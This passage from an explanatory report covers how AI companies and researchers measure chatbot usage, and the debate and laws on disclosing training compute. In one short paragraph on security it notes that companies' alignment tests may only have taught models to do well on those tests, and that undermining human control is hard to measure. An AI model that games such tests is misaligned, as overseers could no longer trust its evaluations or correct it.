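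| OpenRouter | Requests that developers send through it | Continuous | Token | Rankings of models by tokens | Use that goes directly to developers |
| Epoch AI's ChatGPT Usage explorer | 5,000 American panel members | Members' past use | Message | Charts in an online explorer | The text of the messages |
| Rutgers University's panel | 65,689 American adults | July 2025 to June 2026 | Conversation | Totals in an online dashboard | The conversations |
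| Epoch AI's polls | American adults | March and July 2026 files | Person | Survey results, as data files | Use that people forget or don't report |

### From a conversation to a published table

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude use: METR, Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, and the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. The groups used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, which Anthropic's own researchers also use (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes step by step how the company turns conversations into statistics.

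Anthropic first drew a random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 for each group. It sampled only people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, which left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic train models on their data.

Claude then read each conversation and answered the researchers' questions about it. For example, if a user wanted help with a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, and the researchers had asked what task the user was working on, Claude might answer "writing a complaint about a rented flat". A program turned these answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then grouped similar ones using a standard method called K-means clustering. Claude wrote a name and description for each group, such as "letters about housing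 problems". For multiple-choice questions, the tool just counted the answers.

To protect privacy, the tool dropped or merged groups with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic's staff then read every remaining description and withheld details of how people had got around the company's safeguards. In each study, they edited or removed 1.8 to 3.3 percent of the groups, which contained about 3 to 4 percent of the conversations. The letter to the landlord would appear only as one conversation in a group of perhaps 1,400. The researchers received the descriptions and counts, and Anthropic has published the same files.

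Errors are hard to catch in this system because nobody reads the conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading groups from the real data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled Claude.

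Claude will answer a researcher's question even when the conversation contains no relevant evidence, so the wording of the question matters. If researchers ask it to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, making problems seem far more common than they are. The instructions for naming groups of conversations also slightly favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, so a group's name can sound worse than most of the conversations in it.

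In an earlier check, Anthropic found that about 3 percent of conversations didn't clearly match their group's description. That check covered only conversation topics. Stanford's finding that more than half of the conversations involved handing consequential tasks to Claude depends on a different kind of judgement, so the 3 percent figure doesn't apply to it.

Group sizes are also approximate. About a tenth of conversations in the Claude app cover several topics, but the tool puts each conversation in a single group. A second run on the same data would also produce different groups. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice questions for measuring how common something is.

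### What outsiders can recalculate

Analysts can combine OpenAI's tables to answer questions that OpenAI didn't. The first version of Signals gave each age group's share of the messages on every topic, but not each topic's share of the messages from every age group. As an invented example, suppose that writing makes up 20 percent of all messages, and that people aged 18 to 24 send 40 percent of all messages and 30 percent of those about writing. The share of young adults' messages that concern writing is then:

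0.30 × 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 15 percent

The same method doesn't work for some combinations. The first version had one table for age and topic and another for topic and work, but none that combined all three, so an analyst couldn't find out how much of young adults' writing was for work.

Outsiders can't correct OpenAI's classifications without the messages it classified. But OpenAI has published the instructions it gave its classifier. Researchers could apply them to WildChat or to conversations users have donated, and see how much a small change in the instructions' wording affects the results.

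OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts before it calculates shares. This provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single message from the results. With OpenAI's setting, adding or removing one message changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, apart from a tiny allowance for exceptions. A rough calculation from OpenAI's formula puts the noise at only a few messages per count, too few to matter for a worldwide share.

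Small samples are a bigger problem for detailed figures. Suppose that 500 of the 100,000 messages came from one country, and that 5 percent of messages in that country were about coding. The sample would usually contain between 15 and 35 coding messages, or 3 to 7 percent. If OpenAI divided 100,000 messages among 165 activities in 100 countries, it would have an average of about six messages for each combination of activity and country. Figures that detailed need a much larger sample or data from many months.

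### Whose use the figures describe

Claude's users differ from the American workforce as a whole. Anthropic began surveying them in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to records of the respondents' Claude use. Only 12 percent of respondents were women, and about 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of American workers. Respondents may differ from other users, but computing and mathematics also make up a similar share of Claude's use.

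Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that coding help has fallen to 4.6 percent of consumer ChatGPT requests. In Anthropic's June data, about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations produced code or other technical work. Neither figure is a good estimate for AI use as a whole.

Even the occupations in the Economic Index are easy to misread, because Anthropic infers them from tasks. Managers made up 23 percent of the survey's respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other kinds of work. A reader who treated shares of tasks as shares of people would greatly underestimate how many managers use Claude.

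Missing business traffic also distorts the published usage data. OpenAI excludes business accounts from its consumer tables and acknowledges that the tables probably understate work use. It publishes a separate series on businesses, called Enterprise Signals. Anthropic's Economic Index includes API requests that customers send directly to Anthropic, but not those sent through cloud companies.

Even among individual users, results can differ a great deal by product. In an Anthropic study of how people use Claude for research, data analysis accounted for 33.7 percent of Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

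When people switch from a chatbot to an agent, they may send far fewer messages for the same work. Producing a blog post or article takes a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code. If writers moved from chat to Claude Code and wrote as many posts as before, their message count would fall sharply. The decline in coding help on ChatGPT may partly reflect a similar move by programmers to coding agents.

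Counting conversations reduces this problem but gives large and small jobs equal weight. In Anthropic's data on work use, a typical conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Each counts as one conversation, although the app takes at least 15 times as many tokens as the explanation. Token counts are better for estimating how much inference people need, and surveys are better for estimating how many people AI affects.

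The definition of a category can matter as much as the choice of unit. When Rutgers University assigned each conversation one main subject from a list of 28, health was the most common, at 10.2 percent of conversations. A separate classification that counted emotional support as health put the share at 22 percent. Both figures can be right, but an analyst who used the first for 2025 and the second for 2026 would see health questions appear to double.

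Revised data can create the same kind of false trend. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that the October release shows a smaller increase in information-seeking than earlier data did. Analysts can avoid a false trend by taking the whole series from one release instead of adding the newest months to an old download. OpenAI's publications also use different denominators. A June report on the spread of ChatGPT gives shares of weekly users, which analysts can't combine directly with shares of messages.

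Short samples can make seasonal changes look like trends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. School questions on the Rutgers panel fell by half over the winter break. The two editions of the Economic Index before June sampled one week in November and one in February, so a comparison between them can't separate seasonal effects from lasting changes. Anthropic (2026) points out that the February week also coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Daily sampling makes seasonal effects visible, but analysts will need more than a year of it to correct for them.

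### Shares without volumes

A falling share can hide rapid growth. Suppose that coding falls from 40 to 35 percent of AI use while total use triples. The growth in coding use is:

(0.35 ÷ 0.40) × 3 ≈ 2.6

People use AI for coding about 2.6 times as much as before, although a chart of coding's share of total use would show a decline. The amount of coding use would have fallen only if total use had grown by less than 14 percent.

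Rijo reports that writing fell from 34 to 21 percent of ChatGPT requests after July 2024. The number of writing requests still increased if total requests grew by more than 62 percent. ChatGPT has grown so much since then that people almost certainly send it more writing requests than they did in 2024.

Coding's share of messages can also fall when no user codes less. In the invented example, suppose the original users still send 100 messages a day, 40 of them about coding. Total use has tripled to 300 messages, 105 of them about coding, so new users send 200 messages, of which 65, or 32.5 percent, are about coding. The overall share falls from 40 to 35 percent only because coding makes up a smaller share of the new users' messages. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, which describes its early users as highly technical and finds that its newest users bring tasks from lower-paid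 occupations.

An analyst has to follow the same people over time to tell whether a change in AI use comes from new users or from existing users changing their habits. Anthropic's programme for outside researchers doesn't allow this, because each study draws a new random sample. The Rutgers panel is more promising, since its members shared twelve months of conversations.

To calculate growth, analysts also need totals for both dates, which companies publish irregularly. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the United Nations University's summary of a 2025 study, gives one total in its title. An analyst can multiply that total by a topic's share to estimate the topic's daily volume in 2025. To measure the topic's growth since then, the analyst would need a new total that covered the same products and account types.

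### Data donation, transparency reports and direct sharing

In August 2024, AI companies gave outsiders no way to study how people used their products, according to *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation. Nicholas proposed three ways to change this, and researchers or companies have since tried all three.

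In data donation, users give researchers their own chat histories. They can download the files and send them, or install a browser extension that collects the data without the company's help. Nicholas considers the privacy risk low because users choose to take part. But a donated conversation may also describe a relative, colleague or patient who did not agree to this, so researchers still have to protect the text. Rutgers, for example, publishes only totals.

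Donated chats let researchers pursue questions that a company might not choose to study. The Rutgers team found that users asked ChatGPT for evidence in 0.22 percent of political conversations. The main weakness of donation is selection bias, since people who agree to share their chats may use AI differently from those who refuse.

A bigger panel doesn't remove this bias. Suppose everyone has the same number of conversations, and a fifth of users devote 30 percent of theirs to health while the rest devote 5 percent. Health then makes up 10 percent of all conversations. If the first group is half as likely to join the panel, health will make up about 7.8 percent of the panel's conversations, however many people take part. Researchers can partly correct for age or sex by comparing the panel with the population, but they rarely know how many people stayed away because of what they had discussed.

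For a transparency report, the company analyses the data itself and publishes summaries. The privacy risk is small, though readers can sometimes work out a figure that the company meant to hide. If a table shows that 70 of 100 conversations had low frustration and 29 had medium, the remaining one must have had high frustration. Anthropic treats such a disclosure as harmful only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

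The Economic Index and Signals are much more useful than an ordinary transparency report because they include data files. But they don't fully meet Nicholas's proposal that companies ask experts in high-risk fields such as health care and education what to publish. In the first version of Signals, health researchers couldn't isolate health advice because it was part of a broad "practical guidance" category that also included tutoring and general how-to questions.

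In direct sharing, a company either lets researchers read its logs or runs calculations on the logs for them. This carries the greatest privacy risk, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and relationships, often with names attached. Companies have so far preferred to run the calculations themselves. According to UNU, the 2025 ChatGPT study used a clean room, a secure system that ran only pre-approved queries and returned results only for groups.

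Anthropic's 2026 pilot also kept the conversations on its own servers. Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. Its contracts with the researchers let it review the results for accuracy, user privacy, confidential company information, and details that could help people misuse Claude. The researchers were otherwise free to publish their findings, including those inconvenient for Anthropic.

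Anthropic tested the privacy protections by giving a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the released groups. The team identified nobody, but it used distinctive phrases in one group's description to link that group to a popular open-source program. This is good evidence that the released files are safe, but it doesn't show whether more detailed data would be safe.

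Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. That will make users harder to identify, but it will also hide uncommon uses, which may include the earliest signs that people have begun to rely on AI for a new kind of work.

In the pilot, METR compared the time people spent on tasks using different Claude models with Claude's estimates of how long those tasks would have taken without AI. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates also correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, which supports the method, but the estimates could still be consistently too high. The sample excludes Team and Enterprise customers, so METR can't tell from it whether professional teams save as much time as individual subscribers.

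## Why do companies withhold data, and what would disclosure cost?

AI companies used to publish compute figures that they now keep private. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists the training compute, parameters and training tokens for eight versions of the model in an appendix. The largest took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The appendix also shows how the compute was calculated, so readers can check it.

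Google and its subsidiary DeepMind were similarly open. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives training compute for GPT-3 and for four of their model families. Google's PaLM, the largest, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about eight times as much as GPT-3.

OpenAI changed its disclosure practice in March 2023, when its *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI planned to give more details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. It didn't explain how disclosing training compute would help a competitor or endanger anyone.

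The same report includes charts of how performance depends on compute. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss from smaller models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, with this formula:

loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI drew the chart with GPT-4's compute set to 1. Changing the unit of compute changes a but not b or c, so a reader could estimate from the chart how quickly loss fell as compute grew, but not how much compute GPT-4 used.

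### What rivals could learn from a compute figure

Combined with a capability score, a compute figure shows how efficient a company's methods are. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models. B used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and estimates that A used 10²⁶, give or take a factor of 10. B can't tell from this estimate which company has the better methods. If A then publishes that it used 5 × 10²⁵, B learns that an eightfold improvement in efficiency is possible. B might then move researchers from planning larger training runs to looking for better methods.

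B still wouldn't know whether the advantage came from A's data, model design or reinforcement learning. The figure could also make A's methods look more efficient than they were, because it leaves out any compute that an older model used to generate A's training data.

Rivals can learn more from a model's training compute by combining it with other facts. If they also know the model's active parameters, they can use the usual formula to estimate the number of training tokens. They can also learn more when a company has published its losses, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in late 2026, because each pair of compute and loss values is a point on a scaling curve. Models trained with different methods don't lie on the same curve, though, so a rival couldn't simply fit OpenAI's 2023 formula to the points.

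Other disclosures would give away much more.

| Disclosure | What a rival learns | What an analyst gains |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute of a released model | How efficient the company's methods are overall | A data point for trends in compute and algorithmic progress |
| Compute for each training stage | Where the company thinks extra compute pays off | Figures that are comparable over time |
| Scaling curves | How much a method helps at each size, without paying for the tests | Evidence on whether progress depends on scale |
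| Architecture and training recipe | How to copy the improvement | An explanation of the progress, but little help in measuring it |

Analysts could measure the main trends with the data in the first two rows, while rivals would gain most from the data in the last two. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project that includes all four. Under the proposal, an arms-control agreement between the United States and China would let anyone see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, and run the same experiments, so that countries could notice dangerous research and agree to ban it. The case for publishing one compute figure per model doesn't depend on accepting such a radical proposal.

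### Anthropic's redactions and the case for publishing now

Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report on the pace of the company's research were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of what METR saw, such as training measurements and forecasts for a future model, belongs in the lower half of the table. A forecast, for instance, could show rivals how much Anthropic expected to gain from a change before it had released anything. Anthropic's reason is credible for such material, but the company gave the same reason for all the redactions, so readers can't judge them individually.

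Bachler and two co-authors argue that companies have no good reason to withhold data on training compute. They quote OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in September 2026 that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei, who wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

The companies already have these figures and could publish them at once, but doing so could still hurt them. The competitive harm is probably small for models already on sale. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish volunteered that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so rivals already know that strong models are possible below that level. With exact figures, they would also learn how far below, but that would help them much less than knowing the methods.

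An internal model is a harder case, because disclosing its compute could reveal a change of strategy months before release. Anthropic's argument therefore seems sound for much of what METR saw, while Bachler's seems sound for the total compute of released models.

### Security and misuse

OpenAI's other reason for withholding details in 2023 was safety. Someone who wants to misuse a released model needs access to it, and knowing how many operations its training took doesn't help. A government that wanted to build its own model could use that figure to plan how many chips to buy, but outside estimates already give it a rough idea. A training recipe would be more dangerous, because it would let such a government build a strong model with fewer chips and leave out the safeguards. Companies also have good reason to withhold test results that contain working attacks.

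Secrecy can make safety harder to assess. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Letting more researchers examine the evidence would improve the chance of finding such problems. This is a strong argument for publishing evidence about risk, though compute figures would add to that evidence only indirectly.

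### Legal exposure to investors

Every published figure can also become evidence in a lawsuit. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns of "dual misrepresentation risk", meaning that a company whose disclosures under AI laws differ from what it tells investors could face claims under those laws and under securities or consumer law. An earlier count by Cooley (2026) found 7 AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Those suits involve claims about AI in general, so the counts don't measure the risk of publishing compute figures.

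Suppose a company tells investors that its methods are the most efficient in the industry, then publishes figures showing that it used twice as much compute as a rival for an equally capable model. Shareholders could sue over the original claim. Withholding the figures could reduce this risk, but so could avoiding claims that the company's own data contradict.

Withholding information also carries legal risk. Secretariat's *Trends in AI Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) describes allegations that a company spoke generically of difficulties that might arise when they already had, and disclosed them only when it missed its revenue guidance. Companies that play down training data problems or product delays can face similar claims.

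Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, argue that gaps in Anthropic's disclosures increase financial risk and make it harder for investors to put their money where it is most useful. They point out that over 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic didn't disclose in its filing how much it earned through each or paid each of them. At the time of their article, it also hadn't filed its contracts for computing power.

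A finished model's compute is safer to publish than much of what companies tell investors. The figure describes past work, and the company can support it with its logs, whereas a revenue forecast may turn out badly wrong.

### The lack of a common definition

A reader commenting on Ritchie's article objected that companies would count FLOP in different ways and that an operation on an old chip isn't worth the same as one on a new chip. Both points are correct, but the resulting errors would be much smaller than those in many current estimates.

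Suppose two companies train identical models, each using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, the same amount for reinforcement learning, and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate synthetic data. The first company reports only pretraining and counts a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, so it publishes 4.5 × 10²⁴. The second includes all three uses and counts the multiplication and addition separately, so it publishes 2.1 × 10²⁵. The published figures differ by a factor of 4.7, whereas Epoch's speculative estimates can be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. A short note on what each figure includes would let analysts correct most of the difference between the two companies' figures.

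Companies would need more detailed rules to report how they divide their compute among uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the chip type and chip-hours of every job, then weight the hours by chip type. The weights can greatly change the reported split. If research used 96,000 hours on GB200 chips and customers used 96,000 hours on H100s, research would have half of the chip-hours. But a GB200 has 2.53 times the peak speed of an H100, so by that measure research would have 72 percent of the compute.

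### Does competition force companies to be secretive?

Companies' scores in the 2025 transparency index ranged from 14 to 95. If competition left them no choice, they would all disclose about equally little. Xiong and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly reflects how much a company prioritizes transparency, rather than systemic pressures.

Competition poorly explains why AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but left it out in 2025. The figure, 6 × 10²³ FLOP, was only about twice GPT-3's compute, so rivals could have learned very little from it. Several other companies disclosed their compute for the first time in 2024, in reports requested for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Some had apparently kept quiet because nobody had given them a reason to publish.

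The range of scores is weaker evidence about companies at the frontier. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs scored highest, but they sell mainly to businesses and don't make the most capable models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the middle. These companies have more valuable secrets to lose than IBM does, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that they want to avoid a low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

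Frontier developers still have some choice about what they disclose. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) describes xAI's legal challenge to a California law that requires companies to publish high-level information about their training data. Anthropic and OpenAI faced similar competition but responded to the law differently.

A company that discloses its compute when no other company does helps its rivals and learns nothing in return. If all the leading companies disclosed at once, each would learn about the others, and the company with the most efficient methods would lose the most. Secrecy can therefore be reasonable for each company even if most of them would lose little by giving it up together.

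### Would sharing internal models slow the race?

Under one proposal, a company that uses a new model internally would have to give researchers at rival companies access to it. Supporters expect this to slow AI development. Companies build better coding models partly because these models help their own researchers produce the next generation sooner. If rivals could use the same models, this advantage would mostly disappear, and companies would have less reason to invest in building them.

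Suppose a new coding model would cost $1 billion to develop, bring in $0.7 billion from customers, and give the company a research lead worth another $0.8 billion. The company would build it, because the total benefit is $1.5 billion. If sharing reduced the value of the research lead to $0.2 billion, the benefit would fall to $0.9 billion and the company would abandon the project. But if customers would pay $1.2 billion, the company would go ahead either way. Coding models already earn a lot of money, so a sharing rule might stop fewer projects than its supporters hope.

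The rule could also speed up progress at first, because lagging companies would get better research tools immediately, while the leaders' weaker incentives would affect only later investments. Rivals might train their own models on the shared model's answers. Regulators would have to stop companies from sharing a weakened version or charging so much that nobody used it.

Publishing internal data could help trailing competitors too, by pointing them to promising research or helping them raise money. One reply is that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that people in the industry know much of what the public doesn't. Some advocates of disclosure mention the Manhattan Project, which American officials hid from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. That comparison is more convincing when applied to foreign governments than to American companies, which probably spy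 on one another much less effectively.

It's also unclear whether a closer race would be more dangerous. A company with a comfortable lead can spend more time on safety, and it might stop doing so if rivals caught up. Better public information could instead push every company to spend more time on safety. There is little evidence on how companies respond to either kind of pressure, so I can't say which outcome is more likely.

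These arguments matter much less for disclosing a released model's compute. A compute figure doesn't give rivals a research tool, so disclosing it would help them less than sharing a model would, and it would do little to weaken the incentive to build one.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Companies could still help analysts by publishing less precise or delayed data. The table shows how four approaches would treat a model released in December 2026 that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

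| Approach | What the public would see | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in December 2027 | Long-term trends for individual companies |
| Range | 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, at release | Recent trends, with some uncertainty |
| Industry total | The combined compute of all companies' training runs in 2026 | Growth of the whole industry |
| Confidential review | An evaluator's conclusion about the company's compute | Claims that need sensitive evidence |

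Delaying disclosure protects companies because methods quickly become outdated. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a rival that matched the efficiency of a year-old model would still need three times as much compute as the leader to get the same result. Analysts could still calculate long-term growth correctly if they dated each figure by the model's release. But they would learn about a change of pace a year late, which matters more when progress is faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, analysts working with a year's delay now miss about as much progress as they would have missed with a two-year delay before.

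Publishing a range instead of an exact figure avoids the wait. In the table, the top of the range is about 3.2 times the bottom, so an analyst who used the geometric midpoint would be off by at most a factor of 1.8. That is better than the factor of 3 that Epoch allows for its "confident" label. Such errors matter little for long trends, but over one year they could make true growth of 5× look like anything from 1.6× to 16×, so analysts would need several models to detect a recent slowdown.

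Disclosing training compute as a range hides a small efficiency advantage better than a large one. If Company A disclosed a range of 3.2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Company B had used 4 × 10²⁶ for an equally capable model, B would learn that A's methods were between 4 and 12.5 times as efficient as its own. If B had used 8 × 10²⁵, it couldn't tell which company was ahead. The range needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, and McCandlish's statement gave only an upper limit.

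Industry totals reveal less about each company, but only if enough companies take part. With two companies, each could subtract its own compute from the total to find the other's. With three, each would learn the combined compute of the other two. Analysts couldn't tell whether a rising total came from larger training runs or more of them, and they couldn't match it to the capability of any one model.

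Some companies' compute totals are already public. For example, you could calculate the growth of Anthropic's compute spending from its accounts. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies also report the shares of compute they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the results. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company devotes 66 percent of its compute to improving capabilities. If a company with that share spent $9.9 billion on compute in a quarter, as Anthropic did, outsiders could estimate that about $6.5 billion went to capabilities research. They would learn a good deal about the company's priorities, but not how much compute any model took.

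Confidential review protects the most sensitive data, but readers have to trust the reviewer. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in METR's report, but he accepts them if Anthropic wouldn't have allowed the investigation otherwise. He also suggests that Congress demand the full version. The total compute of a released model needs less protection. A range published six months after release would give rivals little useful information but would still be more precise than most estimates analysts have for frontier models.

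## Which laws require reporting, and who can read the reports?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a company to publish a model's training compute. The EU's AI Act comes closest by requiring developers to record the figure and give it to regulators on request. California and New York use compute to decide which models their laws cover, but don't collect the figure.

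| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About 10²³ FLOP for documentation, 10²⁵ for notification | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Required data on compute | Training compute, training time and energy use | None | None | Training activities and large computing clusters |
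| Recipient of reports | The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Department of Commerce |
| What the public sees | A summary of training content, and a list of models once the Commission publishes it | Safety frameworks and a report on each model | The same, plus a list of large developers | Nothing |
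| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets | Developers may redact trade secrets, and public-records requests don't reach their risk reports | As in California | The Defense Production Act restricts release |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |

Suppose a company releases a model called Osprey in January 2027. Pretraining and reinforcement learning took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and an older model used another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate training data for Osprey.

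### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, which reprints a Commission announcement. Its developer must then draw up technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content, among other duties listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible harm on a large scale. The developer must then notify the Commission, under the articles collected in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*.

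A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Osprey would have passed 10²⁵ FLOP in the first tenth of its training, so the Commission could know about it months before customers did. The developer would have to show that the model met the threshold, but wouldn't necessarily have to give the final compute total. If the company never offered Osprey to anyone in the EU and used it only for its own research, the duty to notify might not apply.

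Annex XI of the Act requires the technical documentation to include the compute used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. The developer keeps this documentation and hands it over only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. So companies have to know these figures, as Ritchie notes, but regulators may not have received all of them.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these requirements into a standard form that marks who may receive each item. Businesses that build products on a model can get some of the information, while training compute and energy use go only to regulators. In summer 2025 xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption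 of compliance. Only official technical standards could do that, and the Commission hadn't yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The public would get Osprey's summary of training content. The Commission's template has three size bands for text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Osprey would fall in the top band. If an analyst also knew that the model had 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters, the usual formula would give a minimum of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the true figure, but no maximum.

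The European Commission's *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No such list appears to be public as of early December 2026. In September the Commission wouldn't say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Even a list of names would help analysts. Sam McCandlish has put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10²⁶ FLOP. If one of those models appeared on the list, analysts could infer that its compute was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, which is almost as precise as Epoch's "confident" label. The inference wouldn't always hold, because the Commission can designate a smaller model if it is capable enough, and a developer can argue that a larger one poses no systemic risk.

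The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules on high-risk AI systems. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has begun to question companies about safety incidents, but not about compute. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

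### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This duty is already in effect, according to National Law Review. The report must give the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a few similar items, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. Neither list includes training compute, parameters, tokens or energy use.

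An analyst can't infer from Osprey's report that the model passed the 10²⁶ threshold. A developer can meet the reporting requirement with an ordinary system card, the document commonly published with a new model. Companies publish these cards for smaller models too.

The AI Act and SB 53 also count training compute differently. The AI Act's recitals include the generation of synthetic data. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data. On a plain reading, Osprey's total is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the EU and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in California. If pretraining had used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP less, the totals would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and SB 53 wouldn't cover the model.

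California law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. Developers may also redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

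Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether a model has passed the threshold. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opposition to the bill. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify which models the law covers. Outsiders usually can't verify whether a model meets a compute threshold unless someone discloses the compute.

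The final version of New York's RAISE Act largely copies California's definitions and reporting requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act would have covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in compute, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, but the final version has no cost threshold.

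The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs in two ways that matter to analysts. Large developers must file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. A company on that list has presumably trained, started training or planned to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. For Osprey's developer, its listing would be the only public evidence about compute that either state law produced, and it wouldn't identify the model.

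The new office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would improve safety and transparency. It might therefore be able to require compute figures by regulation, without a new law. California lawmakers removed a power for the attorney general to adjust parts of the state's law by regulation.

### The revoked federal rule

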